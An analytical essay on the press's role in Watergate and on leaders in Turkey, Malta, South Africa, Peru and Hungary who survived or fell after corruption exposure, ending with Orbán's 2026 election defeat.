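Nixon lost most of his popularity in the first eight months of 1973 but stayed in office for another year. A majority supported his removal only after the Judiciary Committee had voted for it. Murray concludes that the public took its cue from congressional leaders as much as from breaking news. Gallup changed the wording of its removal question in 1974, but this cannot explain the late rise in support, which held at 46% to 48% under the new wording from spring to mid-July and then jumped. Watergate was not the only cause of Nixon's low approval ratings. Gallup also points to inflation and the petrol queues of early 1974.

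Nixon lost the presidency for good, but he never stood trial. President Gerald Ford pardoned him in September 1974, although 53% of Americans had said they opposed a pardon if he was found guilty. Courts convicted more than 70 other people, including cabinet members and White House aides.

### The case against the legend

In July 1974, a month before the resignation, Epstein argued in *Commentary* magazine that the press had not uncovered Watergate. In the essay's closing paragraphs, which No Left Turns' *Watergate and the press* (2005) reproduces, he credited "agencies of government itself". He complained that reporters wrote as if the government were a single opponent and overlooked how rival agencies with their own interests were feeding them the story.

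Epstein saw the same mistake in other cases. Outside the Beltway's *Did the Press Uncover Watergate?* quotes his example of Vice President Spiro Agnew, who resigned in October 1973 over an unrelated scandal. The Wall Street Journal won a Pulitzer Prize for revealing the scandal, but the federal prosecutor in Maryland had built the case by bargaining with witnesses and granting them immunity. Epstein argued that the public would have learned of it at trial even if nobody had leaked it.

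Kutler, who wrote what many consider the definitive history, agreed. He found that the Post's reporting closely followed the FBI's work and relied mainly on raw Bureau reports. In his view the press publicised what investigators already knew, and a Democratic Congress and independent courts would have forced Nixon out even if journalists had been timid. The sociologists Gladys and Kurt Lang similarly concluded from opinion polls that the press was a prime mover only in the early phase. Katharine Graham wrote "We didn't bring him down" in a letter to Woodward and Bernstein soon after the resignation, which Poynter quotes. She credited courts, grand juries and congressional committees, even though she had an interest in claiming more for her newspaper.

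The Post also missed important parts of the story, including the tapes and the hush money the White House paid the burglars, according to The Conversation's *Woodward and Bernstein didn't bring down a president in Watergate*. Seymour Hersh reported the hush money payments for the New York Times in January 1973, according to OUPblog.

Yet Epstein himself credited the press with one real discovery. FBI agents learned early on that Donald Segretti had run sabotage operations against Democratic candidates, but prosecutors set the matter aside because it was not directly connected to the break-in. The Post followed a few leaks and got Segretti's acquaintances to describe what he had done. Reporters were free to investigate what else the same people had been doing beyond the burglary that prosecutors had to prove.

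### What the reporting added

Kutler's claim that Nixon would have fallen anyway assumes that the investigators would have continued without publicity. The historian David Greenberg doubts this. Feldstein cites him as saying that it was unclear at first whether the FBI would look beyond the break-in, and that without the Post, the FBI and the Senate might not have kept investigating. Dean, who had helped to run the cover-up, said the Post did just enough to keep the story alive and lent legitimacy to the officials investigating it. His view carries some weight because he knew what worried the White House.

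Holland explains in *Watergate Reconsidered* (2012) how publicity could protect an investigation. With the story in the news, nobody in the Justice Department dared to question the three federal prosecutors, even when they subpoenaed some of the president's closest advisers. Each new story also forced the White House to issue another denial, and when the denials began to collapse in 1973, it had no credibility left.

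The evidence that reporting influenced particular officials is weaker. Woodward says that Ervin's work grew out of the Post's stories, and that Sirica told him the stories had influenced the judge's decision to crack down on the conspirators. Both men were dead by the time Feldstein reported this, and Woodward has an interest in the answer. Sirica was also a harsh sentencer long before Watergate, and people around the courthouse called him "Maximum John". But Feldstein points out that officials have a reason to hide the press's influence, since admitting it would suggest they had not been doing their jobs. Anyone who relies on their testimony will probably underestimate that influence.

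Others besides the Post kept Watergate in public view. George McGovern, Nixon's Democratic opponent, talked about it throughout his campaign, and lawsuits by the Democratic Party and the advocacy group Common Cause forced disclosures. Other newspapers contributed too, and Campbell notes that the Los Angeles Times published Baldwin's first-person account in October 1972.

The Post also gave officials a way around their superiors. Woodward's secret source, whom he and Bernstein called Deep Throat, was Mark Felt, the second-ranking official at the FBI, as Felt confirmed in 2005. Nixon had made an outsider, L. Patrick Gray, acting director of the Bureau. Epstein reported in 1974 that prosecutors suspected Felt, in a passage that Faith Matters' *The Definitive Story about the Press's Role in Watergate* (2005) reprints. The prosecutors theorized that FBI executives leaked files to show Nixon that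 Gray could not control the Bureau. Holland, with decades more documents, thinks Felt wanted Gray's job and never meant to dislodge the president. Woodward later gave a kinder account, in which Felt was protecting the Bureau from Nixon.

On any of these accounts, the Post benefited from an existing struggle inside the government. Felt was ambitious, had access to the files, and could not get what he wanted by complaining to Gray. If everyone near the files had owed their position to Nixon, Woodward and Bernstein might have had much less to print.

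### Removing one piece at a time

Without the Post, the criminal case against the seven men would still have gone ahead, and Sirica could still have pressed them to talk. Holland says Felt leaked as much to Time magazine as to the Post, so the press would still have covered the story. But the Senate might have been slower to investigate, and the prosecutors might have faced more interference. Bernstein dismisses Kutler's version as "dubious 'if' history", and the same objection applies to anyone who is certain that the Post was essential. Nixon's chances of staying in office would have improved, but no one can say by how much.

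A more trusting judge than Sirica might have accepted the verdicts and passed ordinary sentences, giving McCord less reason to write his letter. But the Senate had created its committee in February, before the letter, and the prosecutors were still working on the witnesses around Dean. Holland credits the prosecutors and the grand jury with breaking the cover-up. Without Sirica, it would probably have lasted longer but still failed.

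Without the tapes, the main evidence against Nixon would have been Dean's word. Polls from August 1973 suggest that might not have been enough to remove him. After Dean had testified for days on television, 71% of Americans thought Nixon was at least partly to blame, but only 26% wanted him out. Later events that raised that figure, such as the dismissal of Cox and the release of edited transcripts, happened because the recordings existed. Kutler believed that Nixon would probably have served out his term without them. Seymour Glanzer, one of the three original prosecutors, said that Nixon's failure to destroy the tapes was what really mattered.

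It is hardest to judge what would have happened if Republicans had controlled Congress. The House Judiciary Committee split exactly along party lines when it voted in October 1973 to begin considering impeachment, according to Potus Geeks, so a Republican majority might never have begun. About two-thirds of House Republicans still opposed impeachment in early August 1974, as Murray notes. Some Democratic votes were also uncertain. Time's *The Fateful Vote to Impeach* describes how party leaders courted Walter Flowers of Alabama, who had seemed the Democrat most likely to vote against impeachment. A Republican Senate might also have questioned Butterfield less thoroughly or not at all, and the tapes could then have stayed secret.

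Nixon would most plausibly have survived if the tapes had been lost. The Democratic majority in the House could impeach him, but convicting him in the Senate took a two-thirds vote, which the Democrats did not have. The recording released on 5 August turned Republicans against him within days, and it might have done so even if Republicans had controlled both chambers. This answer is only probable, because Schudson lists Sirica and the Ervin committee alongside the tapes as things without which Nixon would not have resigned, and if he is right, removing any one of them would have been enough. Chance also mattered, beginning with the guard. During the impeachment vote, James Mann, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, warned that next time there might be "no watchman in the night" (quoted in McKeen 2025, *Annals of Journalism*).

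### What a company lacks

A newspaper that exposed the head of an AI company would have less help from police and courts than the Post had. Police had arrested the Watergate burglars before the Post began reporting on the break-in, whereas misuse of a frontier model may leave no one at the scene for a guard to catch. Judge Sirica could press McCord because he was already trying the case and McCord was facing prison. No judge has that kind of leverage over an executive's subordinates until a prosecutor charges them.

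Congress also had the power to remove Nixon from office. It has no such power over a company's chief executive, whose job depends on directors and shareholders or, at SpaceX, on Elon Musk's own votes.

Finally, investigators could compel Nixon to hand over recordings of his own conversations. A body with subpoena power can demand a company's messages and records, but it has to open a case first. Before then, the company's leaders can hold sensitive discussions in person or set their messages to delete after a few days, so investigators may later find very little.

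## Political leaders who survived exposure, and what ended some of them

Nixon could not replace enough of the people investigating him, and his own party eventually stopped supporting him. Leaders in Turkey, Malta, South Africa and Peru also stayed in office after serious exposure, each relying mainly on a different method. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey was still in power a decade later. The other three eventually lost power, but a published story forced the leader out quickly only in Peru.

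### Turkey: replacing the investigators

On 17 December 2013, Turkish police arrested dozens of people, including businessmen close to Erdoğan, then prime minister, and the sons of three government ministers. The raids made a long corruption investigation public, and four ministers eventually resigned, according to DW (2014). Recordings allegedly of Erdoğan and his inner circle then spread on YouTube and Twitter, as Bipartisan Policy Center's *Political Corruption Scandal Spreads in Turkey* describes. As in Watergate, investigators had a case before the press had much of the story.

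Prosecutors could charge the businessmen and the ministers' sons. Parliament could act against the ministers themselves, but only if the justice minister sent it the prosecutors' files.

The government began with the police, perhaps because it controlled them directly. The columnist Kadri Gürsel explained in a New York Times report, archived by News Sniffer, that the government had no legal power to remove judges or prosecutors. Within days it had removed about 100 officers, including the Istanbul police chief, and two extra prosecutors had joined the case, according to Human Rights Watch (2013). On 7 January it removed some 350 more in Ankara. According to local reports cited by RFE/RL, these included the heads of the financial crime and organised crime units, and many of the officers were moved to traffic departments.

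The legal protection for prosecutors lasted only a few weeks longer. Turkey's High Council of Judges and Prosecutors, which the justice minister headed, could reassign them. The council moved Istanbul's chief prosecutor and five of his deputies, and The Jordan Times reported signs that officials brought in since December were winding the case down. Another 96 judges and prosecutors lost their posts in a single night, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkish judicial purge brings corruption investigation to halt*. By February the justice minister had returned the files on ministers instead of sending them to parliament. Al-Monitor (2014) reported that wiretaps were still reaching the media daily despite an official blackout, but the officials who could have acted on them were gone.

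Erdoğan called the investigation an attempted "judicial coup" by followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. Gülen's sympathisers did have considerable influence in the police and judiciary, so the accusation was plausible, but it left open whether ministers had taken bribes. The suspected motives of the people behind the case became Erdoğan's main defence, whereas Mark Felt's motives for leaking to the Washington Post stayed hidden for decades.

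Erdoğan's party won the local elections of March 2014, and he won the presidency that August. In December a judicial board suspended the four prosecutors who had led the investigation, accusing them of abusing their authority.

### Malta: police who did not investigate

The Panama Papers revealed in 2016 that Keith Schembri, chief of staff to Prime Minister Joseph Muscat, and Konrad Mizzi, a minister in his government, had secret companies. The journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia pursued the story. Other reports alleged links between those companies and 17 Black, a secret company owned by the businessman Yorgen Fenech.

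Muscat could have dismissed both men, his cabinet could have insisted on it, and the police could have investigated. Three judges who later held a public inquiry found that none of them did what the evidence called for (summarised in Delia, 2021). The judges criticised the police for failing to investigate serious allegations and held the cabinet collectively responsible for not acting after the Panama Papers and the 17 Black revelations. They also found that the prime minister's office had organised a plan to isolate Caruana Galizia.

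Muscat therefore did not need a purge like Erdoğan's. A leader whose police are already passive can leave them in their posts, which gives outsiders no dismissals to protest. Muscat called an early election for June 2017 and won it, although Maltese voters had been able to read about the secret companies for more than a year.

On 16 October 2017 a car bomb killed Caruana Galizia. The police, who had not pursued the corruption allegations, now had to investigate a murder. Muscat did not announce his resignation until late 2019, more than three and a half years after the Panama Papers, when police arrested Fenech and large protests followed. Prosecutors allege that Fenech masterminded the killing. He was awaiting trial in 2021 and denied the accusation, according to The Independent's *Malta government created 'culture of impunity'*.

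*Maltese state responsible for journalist's assassination* (Ebrahimi, 2021) reports that protests forced Muscat out. The judges found no proof that the government was involved in the journalist's murder, but they held the state responsible for the atmosphere that put her life at risk. They held Muscat indirectly responsible because he had not acted against Schembri and Mizzi. Sight Magazine notes that their conclusions were not binding on the government, and the opposition complained that many of Muscat's ministers still held public office.

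Graves and Shabbir record that European regulators, which Muscat did not control, had earlier shut down Malta's Pilatus Bank. The regulators had no power over a prime minister with a parliamentary majority.

Caruana Galizia's reporting had made the public aware of the secret companies before her death, so people could see why a businessman's arrest in the murder inquiry mattered to the government. Without that reporting, the murder might have looked like a private crime.

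### South Africa: keeping the party

Jacob Zuma, South Africa's president from 2009, was close to the Guptas, three brothers whose companies won large government contracts. Reporters had followed the relationship for years. In 2013 the family flew wedding guests into a military air base. *Betrayal of the Promise*, a 2017 report by South African academics, says that someone tried to bribe the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, in 2015. It argues that a "silent coup" had displaced the ruling African National Congress (ANC) as the country's main force for change.

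In mid-2017 two newspapers published stories from about 650 leaked e-mails. Days later a group of reporters began publishing from a collection of between 100,000 and 200,000, according to Brümmer, Sole and Brkic in *The #GuptaLeaks revealed*. The e-mails showed the Gupta family obtaining contracts across government and even handing out ministerial posts.

The first stories came out early because one or more of the intermediaries who had seen the material wanted it published before a meeting of the ANC's executive committee, while the reporters with the full collection were still working cautiously. Zuma was still president eight months later, although Sam Sole, one of the reporters, is quoted in Mail & Guardian as saying that someone had expected the material to be "the silver bullet" that would remove him at once.

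Prosecutors and tax investigators could have acted, but according to a book by the journalist Jacques Pauw, Zuma and his associates infiltrated and dismantled the tax and law enforcement agencies. Parliament could also remove the president through a vote of no confidence, and it held one on 8 August 2017. The ballot was secret, so ANC members could vote against him without their party knowing. Up to 40 of them did, and he survived by 21 votes, according to Gupta Leaks' *Why you should care about the #GuptaLeaks* (2017). The secret ballot protected the rebels from punishment, but it also kept them from knowing how many others would join until the result showed that dozens had.

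Zuma's term as party leader ended that December, and the ANC chose Cyril Ramaphosa to succeed him over Zuma's preferred candidate. A national election was due in 2019, and the new leadership had its own reasons to want Zuma gone before then. In February 2018 the party withdrew its support and he resigned as president. The Guptas' business empire had survived the earlier accusations, but it collapsed once their friend Zuma was out of power, as TechCentral's *How the Gupta empire came tumbling down* (2018) recounts.

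Parliament kept Zuma in August and his party dropped him in February, although the evidence against him was much the same. Adi Eyal, who worked on the leaks, said in GIJN's *Were the Gupta Leaks South Africa's Watergate?* that Zuma would not have gone without the infighting in the ANC, and that the leaks were "the right ammunition at the right time". His view carries weight because it gives his own project less credit. The timing of the ANC's leadership contest also supports him, since the party holds one every five years. The leaks therefore did not cause the contest, although they may have helped Ramaphosa win.

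### Peru: buying everyone who mattered

Peru offers the best evidence about what a leader thinks he has to control, because the bribes there were documented. Alberto Fujimori was president from 1990, and Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the national intelligence service, bribed judges, politicians and the media on his behalf. Montesinos kept receipts, made people sign contracts, and secretly filmed many of the payments. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used the receipts and videos to work out how much he paid each group between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to secure Fujimori a third term.

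Exposure had begun earlier, in 1997, when Channel 2, the second-largest television station, reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government stripped the channel's majority owner, the Israeli-born Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship, and the law barred foreigners from owning a station. A compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who owed their position to Montesinos. Ivcher later said that he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months before losing his citizenship.

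Congress, the courts and the elections board could have acted on such reports. Montesinos paid members of all three, and he paid television owners far more.

| Who was paid | Typical payments | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 a month | Under $300,000 | Ten more than Fujimori's own 51, out of 120 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 a month for senior judges | About $250,000 | Three of five on the Supreme Court, and a friendly judge for each sensitive case below it |
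| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million a month for the three largest | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

McMillan and Zoido call their total for judges a guess because they lacked payment data for many of those involved. Even if the true total were several times higher, television would still have cost more. Channel 4 alone received five times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

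The last column helps explain the size of the bribes. Montesinos needed ten opposition members for a majority and recruited twelve, plus five more who stayed in their parties and informed for him. Because he had two more than he needed, no single member could demand a very large bribe by threatening to leave. He had no such margin with television because, as in Besley and Prat's model, any popular station that broke away could broadcast the story, however many others he had paid.

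McMillan and Zoido add a second reason, that television creates common knowledge. A judge's ruling or a legislator's speech could not become common knowledge unless a widely watched channel covered it. Montesinos said that an opposition candidate's press conference "never existed" because no television channel had aired it, though one small cable channel had.

They describe the argument with a function, *V(M, J)*, which gives the value of control to Montesinos. *M* is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and *J* does the same for the judiciary. They suggest the following pattern:

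- *V(1, 0)* > 0, so controlling only the media is worth something;
- *V(1, 1)* > *V(1, 0)*, so adding the judges is worth more;
- *V(0, 1)* = 0, so controlling only the judges is worth nothing.

This is McMillan and Zoido's interpretation of the prices and the regime's fall, and they did not estimate the values separately. Prices are also an imperfect guide to power, because television owners were few and rich, while there were more corruptible judges than Montesinos could use. A judge might have been just as dangerous to him and still have sold cheaply. McMillan and Zoido recognise both points, but note that the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to buy.

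Montesinos bribed every channel but Channel N, a cable station with tens of thousands of viewers and a subscription price that most Peruvians could not afford. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially healthy newspaper whose owners valued its reputation. Montesinos may have thought the station harmless, or known that the owners would refuse a bribe.

On 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a leaked video at a press conference. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to join Fujimori's side. Montesinos ordered the other station owners to play down the video and warned them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." Channel N showed it over and over. The larger channels then broadcast it too, perhaps because so many people already knew about it that silence was useless. Kouri went on television to claim the money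 was a personal loan, which probably helped spread the story.

Fujimori could not easily sacrifice Montesinos, because Montesinos's collection of videos could destroy him too. That November he resigned by fax from Japan, six months after winning his third term. Venezuelan authorities caught Montesinos and returned him to Peru, where more than 1,400 people faced criminal charges. As with Nixon, the decisive evidence was a recording the regime had made for its own purposes.

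### What differed

| | Could the leader neutralise investigators? | Could his party gain by removing him? | Which outlets stayed free? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Yes, within weeks | Probably not; he was the country's most popular politician | Some, and recordings spread online | He became president |
| Malta | Yes on corruption, but not on the murder | Not in 2017, when he won; more so by late 2019 | Caruana Galizia's own reporting, among others | He left after more than three and a half years |
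| South Africa | Largely, if Pauw is right | Yes, once a rival led it | Several newspapers and websites | He left eight months after the leaks |
| Peru | Yes, by bribery | Probably not; he had built the party around himself | A few publications and one cable channel | He fell two months after the video |

Some outlet published the facts in all four countries, so the presence of a free outlet cannot explain why only some leaders fell. It may still be necessary for a leader to fall. Peru comes closest to showing that, because the regime collapsed when it lost control of television. In Malta, Muscat did not stop reporters from publishing, but he stayed in office for years longer because the police did not pursue the allegations. In McMillan and Zoido's terms, *V(0, 1)* was well above zero there. They limit their finding to Peru in the 1990s, though they think it may extend to other new democracies.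 Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's allies took over much of the press, is a better test of how far it extends.

Control of investigators explains the delays better, especially control over who takes over a case. Nixon dismissed one special prosecutor and got another who was just as determined, whereas the replacements in Istanbul appeared to be closing the case. Turkish law barred ministers from removing prosecutors, but this made little difference because a council headed by a minister could remove them.

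In South Africa, the leader's party seems to have mattered most. Pérez-Liñán (2018), in *Impeachment or Backsliding?*, found the same thing among Latin American presidents who lost office between 1992 and 2018 through impeachment, a declaration of incapacity, or resignation before an expected impeachment. Large protests almost always came before their fall, and all of these presidents had lost what he calls their "shield" in congress. Having a majority did not guarantee that protection. Raúl Cubas of Paraguay belonged to a party with 56% of the seats in the lower house, but it split and its largest faction abandoned him.

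Venezuelan politicians were already looking for a way to remove the unpopular president Carlos Andrés Pérez when they found $16 million unaccounted for in a ministry and used it to impeach him. On this account, a scandal often gives legislators a justification for removing a leader they already want gone. A party may also desert a leader because he already looks finished, so its desertion is not always what brings him down. For company chiefs who survived exposure, the comparable question is whether any director stood to gain by replacing them.

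### Why four cases give no rate

The four leaders discussed here all survived exposure at first, but other cases suggest that exposure can work. Iceland's prime minister resigned two days after the Panama Papers appeared, and Pakistan's, Nawaz Sharif, had to resign and later received prison sentences. Carnegie Endowment (2018) counted 21 countries, more than a tenth of all countries, in which corruption had driven a leader from office in five years. Neither set of cases shows how often exposure works, because the Carnegie count leaves out leaders who faced similar allegations and stayed, and the four cases here leave out leaders who fell right away.

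A systematic study would need to choose its exposed leaders without looking at what happened to them. Researchers would record how entrenched each leader was before the story appeared, including how many legislative seats he controlled and how much power he had over prosecutors, then follow each for the same number of years. They would also need a comparison group of leaders who were not exposed, because leaders lose office for many other reasons.

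Pérez-Liñán describes a study of elected presidents in 19 Latin American countries from 1945 to 2010. It found 36 removals, including military coups, in 729 country-years, or about 5% a year. At that rate, a president would have roughly a 22% chance of removal over five years, so if 22% of exposed presidents fell within five years, exposure might have added nothing. The study estimated that the yearly risk of removal by legal means rose from about 1% with no major protests to about 7% with five. Recession and uncompromising political elites also raised the risk. Scandal was not one of the three conditions it reported, so the study cannot isolate the effect of exposure.

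The closest match to the ideal study is *Politicians' ability to survive a scandal* (Rottinghaus, 2014), which covers US scandals involving presidents, governors and their staff from 1972 to 2011. It measures how long each scandal lasted and whether it ended in resignation or dismissal. The median presidential scandal lasted six months. Elected officials were more likely to survive than appointees, which fits Turkey, where the ministers left office and Erdoğan stayed. Executives facing more opposition in the legislature were less likely to survive. Public approval had no effect.

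That last finding is surprising, since one might expect approval to influence legislators. It may do so more slowly than the data could show, or only when an election is close. Rottinghaus has since extended the collection to more than 800 scandals and writes in The Fulcrum that politicians in recent decades have survived longer and faced fewer consequences. His article *Do Scandals Matter?* adds that the effects vary by period and institution. An average over fifty years could therefore mislead anyone predicting the next case.

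These American figures don't show how often entrenched leaders survive exposure. Many of the scandals were personal or concerned nominees and junior staff, and few of the politicians could choose who investigated them. Graves and Shabbir cover more countries, but their 8% is the share of jurisdictions where an official lost office, not the share of exposed leaders who did. For comparison, they cite a study by James Hamilton in which 6% of American investigative prize entries mentioned a resignation. Journalists probably enter their most successful work, which would raise that figure, but the entries covered only the previous twelve months and missed later results.

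Even a much better study would miss the leaders who were best at preventing exposure. If Channel N had taken Montesinos's money and the other outlets had ignored the video, nobody compiling a list of exposed presidents would have known to include Fujimori.

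## Hungary: exposure under captured media, and the defeat of Viktor Orbán in 2026

Viktor Orbán was prime minister of Hungary from 2010 to 2026. His allies bought many of the country's news outlets and his government kept those outlets profitable with public money, so he did not need to send television owners monthly bribes as Montesinos did in Peru. Independent reporters went on publishing damaging stories about his circle, but for years the people they named mostly kept their positions. Voters removed Orbán from office in April 2026.

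### Laws, advertising and purchases

Orbán's right-wing party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, so it could rewrite the constitution and the media laws without any other party's votes. The new laws created a Media Council to supervise broadcasters, and parliament elected its members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote. That threshold normally forces parties to compromise on candidates. Hispán (2026) explains in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, a report for the Council of Europe, that Fidesz instead used its majorities to choose key office-holders in the Media Council, the Constitutional Court and the prosecution service, leaving later majorities little room to undo its choices. In 2021 Klubrádió, a talk station critical of the government, lost its Budapest frequency after the Media Council refused to renew its licence, but it continued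 online.

The government was also the country's largest advertiser, so it could reward friendly outlets and deprive others of revenue without banning anything. The watchdog Mérték Media Monitor found that in 2014 a large share of the advertising of five state-owned companies went to firms belonging to Lajos Simicska, an old ally of Orbán. Simicska fell out with Orbán in 2015 and turned his outlets against Fidesz, and within two years his firms had lost all of that advertising. Mérték's research suggests that up to 90% of state advertising money later went to pro-Fidesz media, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary's media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election*.

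Investors friendly to the government also bought outlets. According to Central European Times' *From ‘Germanisation’ to ‘Repolanisation’ and beyond*, TV2, the second-largest commercial channel, was acquired by a company owned by Andy Vajna, a film producer the government had put in charge of film policy. In October 2016 the Austrian owner of *Népszabadság*, the leading left-wing daily, suspended publication without warning and blamed the paper's losses. The paper had recently reported that a minister travelled to a wedding by helicopter. The losses were real, so the closure alone does not prove a political motive. But within weeks the owner sold the publishing company to a firm with ties to Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán, which makes the commercial explanation harder to accept.

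In November 2018 pro-government owners gave their outlets as charitable donations to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation. It received some 476 outlets from 15 publishers according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian government decree hinders antitrust inspection of giant right-wing media holding* (2018), or more than 400 outlets according to Szakacs and Dunai (2018), reporting for Reuters. On 5 December the government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance. The Hungarian Competition Authority then announced that the law no longer allowed it to examine the merger.

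Owners do not usually give away profitable businesses. *Consolidation of the pro-government media in Hungary* (Frynia, 2018) assumes that the government pressed them to do so and would repay them in other ways, such as public contracts. It also describes the foundation as insurance against another owner breaking with Orbán, as Simicska had. Once a single foundation run by loyalists held hundreds of outlets, the government no longer had to buy each owner's silence separately, as it would in Besley and Prat's model.

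In 2018, Frynia described the news site Index as the main opposition outlet. In 2020, a pro-government businessman bought into the company that sold its advertising. Index's editor-in-chief, Szabolcs Dull, warned publicly that the site's independence was in danger, and its management dismissed him in July. More than 70 journalists resigned, and many of them founded a new site, Telex. Index continued under the same name with different staff, so habitual readers might not have noticed the change.

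### What capture left open

Mérték Media Monitor's best-known estimate of the government's reach comes from *Fidesz-friendly media dominate everywhere* (2019), which added up the 2017 revenues of companies that owned nationally known political news brands.

| What the estimate includes | Pro-government share of revenue |
|---|---|
| The foundation's outlets only, leaving public media out of the market | Nearly 39% |
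| All pro-government companies, leaving public media out of the market | 64% |
| All pro-government companies and public media | 77.8% |

These are shares of money, which can differ a lot from shares of attention. Public media received 94 billion forints (about €300 million) in 2017, and would have received it even if few people had watched. Companies such as TV2 also earn much of their revenue from entertainment. On the other hand, the estimate omits local outlets owned by municipalities and the many independent radio stations that broadcast news bulletins prepared by the public broadcaster.

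Audience figures are less lopsided. In a 2018 survey of internet users, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that 60% had used the independent channel RTL Klub for news in the previous week, against 37% for TV2 and 23% for the public broadcaster. According to the European Journalism Observatory, a 2019 study by Mérték and the polling company Medián found that Hungarians consumed far more pro-government than independent news. The Observatory adds that an overwhelming majority relied only on pro-government sources. That claim is hard to reconcile with RTL's reach, although the Reuters survey missed people without internet access, who are probably older and more dependent on public media.

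Independent newsrooms could therefore publish almost anything they could prove. Investigative sites such as Direkt36 and Átlátszó lived on donations, memberships and grants. According to the Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026), Telex and the YouTube channel Partizán received more money than any other civic group in Hungary from a scheme that lets taxpayers donate 1% of their income tax. A government bill to fine and ban organisations with foreign funding, which was later shelved, drove donations to record levels. Access was much harder to get, because officials left reporters' questions unanswered and kept them out of events. Few independent outlets covered the countryside.

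Hungary had a dozen outlets that would print damaging stories, but a pensioner who watched the public channel and read the county newspaper might never see those stories. Someone who read Telex every day could know all about a scandal and correctly suspect that the neighbours did not.

### Why the Pegasus reports led nowhere

In July 2021 Direkt36 and an international group of newsrooms reported that more than 300 Hungarian telephone numbers were on a leaked list of possible targets for Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone. The Israeli company that makes Pegasus says it sells the software only to governments. Amnesty International found traces of Pegasus on the phones of two Direkt36 reporters. That November a senior Fidesz politician, Lajos Kósa, acknowledged that the interior ministry had bought the software.

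Other institutions did open cases. The data protection authority concluded in January 2022 that the surveillance it had examined was lawful. The prosecution service closed its investigation in June, finding no crime. Between those two decisions, Fidesz won its fourth consecutive two-thirds majority, with 54% of the list vote.

Part of the explanation is legal. A Hungarian justice minister could approve surveillance on national security grounds without asking a judge, and the European Court of Human Rights had already ruled in 2016 that this violated the right to privacy. Because the government could call the spying legal, it had little need to deny it. Even an independent prosecutor might have struggled to find an offence.

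The prosecution service matters more in cases where money was missing. OLAF, the European Union's anti-fraud office, found serious irregularities in EU-funded street-lighting contracts won by Elios, a company once part-owned by Orbán's son-in-law. Hungarian police closed their own investigation in 2018 without charging anyone. OLAF can only recommend prosecutions. The European Public Prosecutor's Office can bring them, but Hungary had declined to join it.

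Péter Polt, a former Fidesz member, was chief prosecutor from 2010 to 2025. Orbán's majority had elected him years before these reports appeared, and each term lasted nine years, so Orbán did not have to replace investigators in the middle of a case, as Erdoğan did.

### A leaked speech under a freer press

An earlier case shows how long a Hungarian leader could last after exposure, even before Fidesz captured the media. The Socialist prime minister Ferenc Gyurcsány won re-election in April 2006. A month later, in a closed meeting, he told his party's legislators that they had lied to voters about the economy. A recording leaked that September, and Gyurcsány confirmed it was genuine. Rioters stormed the state television building in Budapest.

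The evidence was a recording of Gyurcsány's own voice, and newspapers and broadcasters were free to report it. He still won a confidence vote within weeks and governed until spring 2009. His legislators had just won four-year terms, so bringing him down could have meant facing angry voters years early.

The Socialists won 43% of the list vote in 2006 and about 19% in 2010, the first parliamentary election after the leak. Hungary also needed an emergency international loan during the financial crisis, so nobody can say how much of the fall the speech caused. But the episode set a pattern in which a parliamentary majority protected the leader and the damage came at elections. It also helped give Orbán the two-thirds majority he used to take over the media. Parliamentary majorities can hold out for years against an exposure that everyone has heard and nobody disputes, so it is risky to attribute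 all of Orbán's later survival to media capture.

### The pardon and the insider

On 2 February 2024 the news site 444.hu reported that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man convicted of covering up sexual abuse at a state children's home. As deputy director, he had pressed victims to withdraw their testimony against the director. Novák resigned on 10 February. Judit Varga, who had countersigned the pardon as justice minister, withdrew from public life the same day.

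One small outlet had achieved more in eight days than the Pegasus reports had in a year. The pardon was an official act that Novák could not deny and that nobody had compelled her to perform, so no prosecutor had to decide anything. Fidesz had presented itself as the protector of children and families, so the story offended its own supporters. The party could also do without her, because Hungary's president has little power and Fidesz could elect another. Orbán promised a constitutional ban on pardons for crimes against children and stayed in office.

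Péter Magyar, a lawyer, had been married to Varga and had held senior posts at state companies. The day after the resignations, he gave a long interview to Partizán in which he accused the government of hiding behind two women and described how a few well-connected families had grown rich. It drew more than two million views in a country of 9.6 million people. Investigative reporters had published much of this before, but Magyar was an insider giving up his position, so Fidesz supporters could not easily dismiss him as a lifelong opponent. He then offered himself as a replacement, which a newspaper cannot do.

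Magyar's party, Tisza, won 29.6% in the European Parliament election of June 2024, against 44.8% for Fidesz. Several smaller opposition parties later withdrew from the 2026 race to avoid splitting the vote. The public broadcaster gave opposition politicians less than 5% of airtime in its main evening news between February and December 2025, according to the Reuters Institute, and its coverage of Magyar was mostly negative. He toured the country and posted videos.

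### The result

Early reports of the 12 April 2026 election gave Tisza 136 or 138 seats. Postal votes, votes cast at foreign missions and transferred votes raised the total to 141, according to Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026). The vote figures below come from the complete count in Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), and the seat breakdown comes from Hispán.

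| Party | List votes | Share | Constituency seats | List seats | Total seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 3,385,890 | 53.18% | 96 | 45 | 141 |
| Fidesz–KDNP | 2,458,337 | 38.61% | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Mi Hazánk (far right) | 358,372 | 5.63% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A two-thirds majority in the 199-seat parliament requires 133 seats. Tisza won 71% of the seats with 53% of the list vote because the electoral rules Fidesz had written favour the largest party.

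### Why Orbán lost

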